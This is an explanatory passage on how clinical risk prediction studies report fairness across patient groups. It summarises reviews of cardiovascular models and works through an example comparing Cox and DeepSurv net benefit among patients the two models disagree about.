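Most published models come with too little information to judge how they affect different groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 widely cited articles on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Some compared accuracy between groups, but none used a formal fairness measure. Of the 14 cardiovascular articles with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from one group. The review covered only highly cited articles found by late 2023, so it may have missed better practice elsewhere.

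Newer models often lack basic checks. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 cardiovascular models published since 2020. Of these, 58% lacked adequate calibration results, 82% lacked a test on a separate population, and half lacked an analysis of net benefit. Only seven models met the study's minimum standard of evidence for clinical use, and models with higher C-indices were no more likely to have complete evidence.

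A fair comparison of a linear and a neural model would use the same data and predictors for both, as *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus* recommends, and would recalibrate both in the same way. For each group, the study should report the number of events, the C-index within the group and against all patients, calibration near the treatment threshold, the shares of cases and non-cases treated, and net benefit compared with treating everyone or nobody.

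The study should also count the patients whom only one of the models would treat, because any difference in net benefit comes entirely from them. Suppose that at a threshold of 10%, Cox and DeepSurv disagree about 50 people in a group of 1,000. DeepSurv alone would treat 25 of them, including four future cases, and Cox alone would treat the other 25, including two. DeepSurv's net benefit is then higher by 2.2 per 1,000 people. With only six cases, the margin of error is about 5 per 1,000, so Cox could easily be the better model for this group.

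The study should therefore include a confidence interval for the difference between the two models in each group. Even then, the researchers may find no disparity only because they looked at the wrong characteristics, a risk described in *KAISEN* (2026), a study of methods for auditing clinical models.
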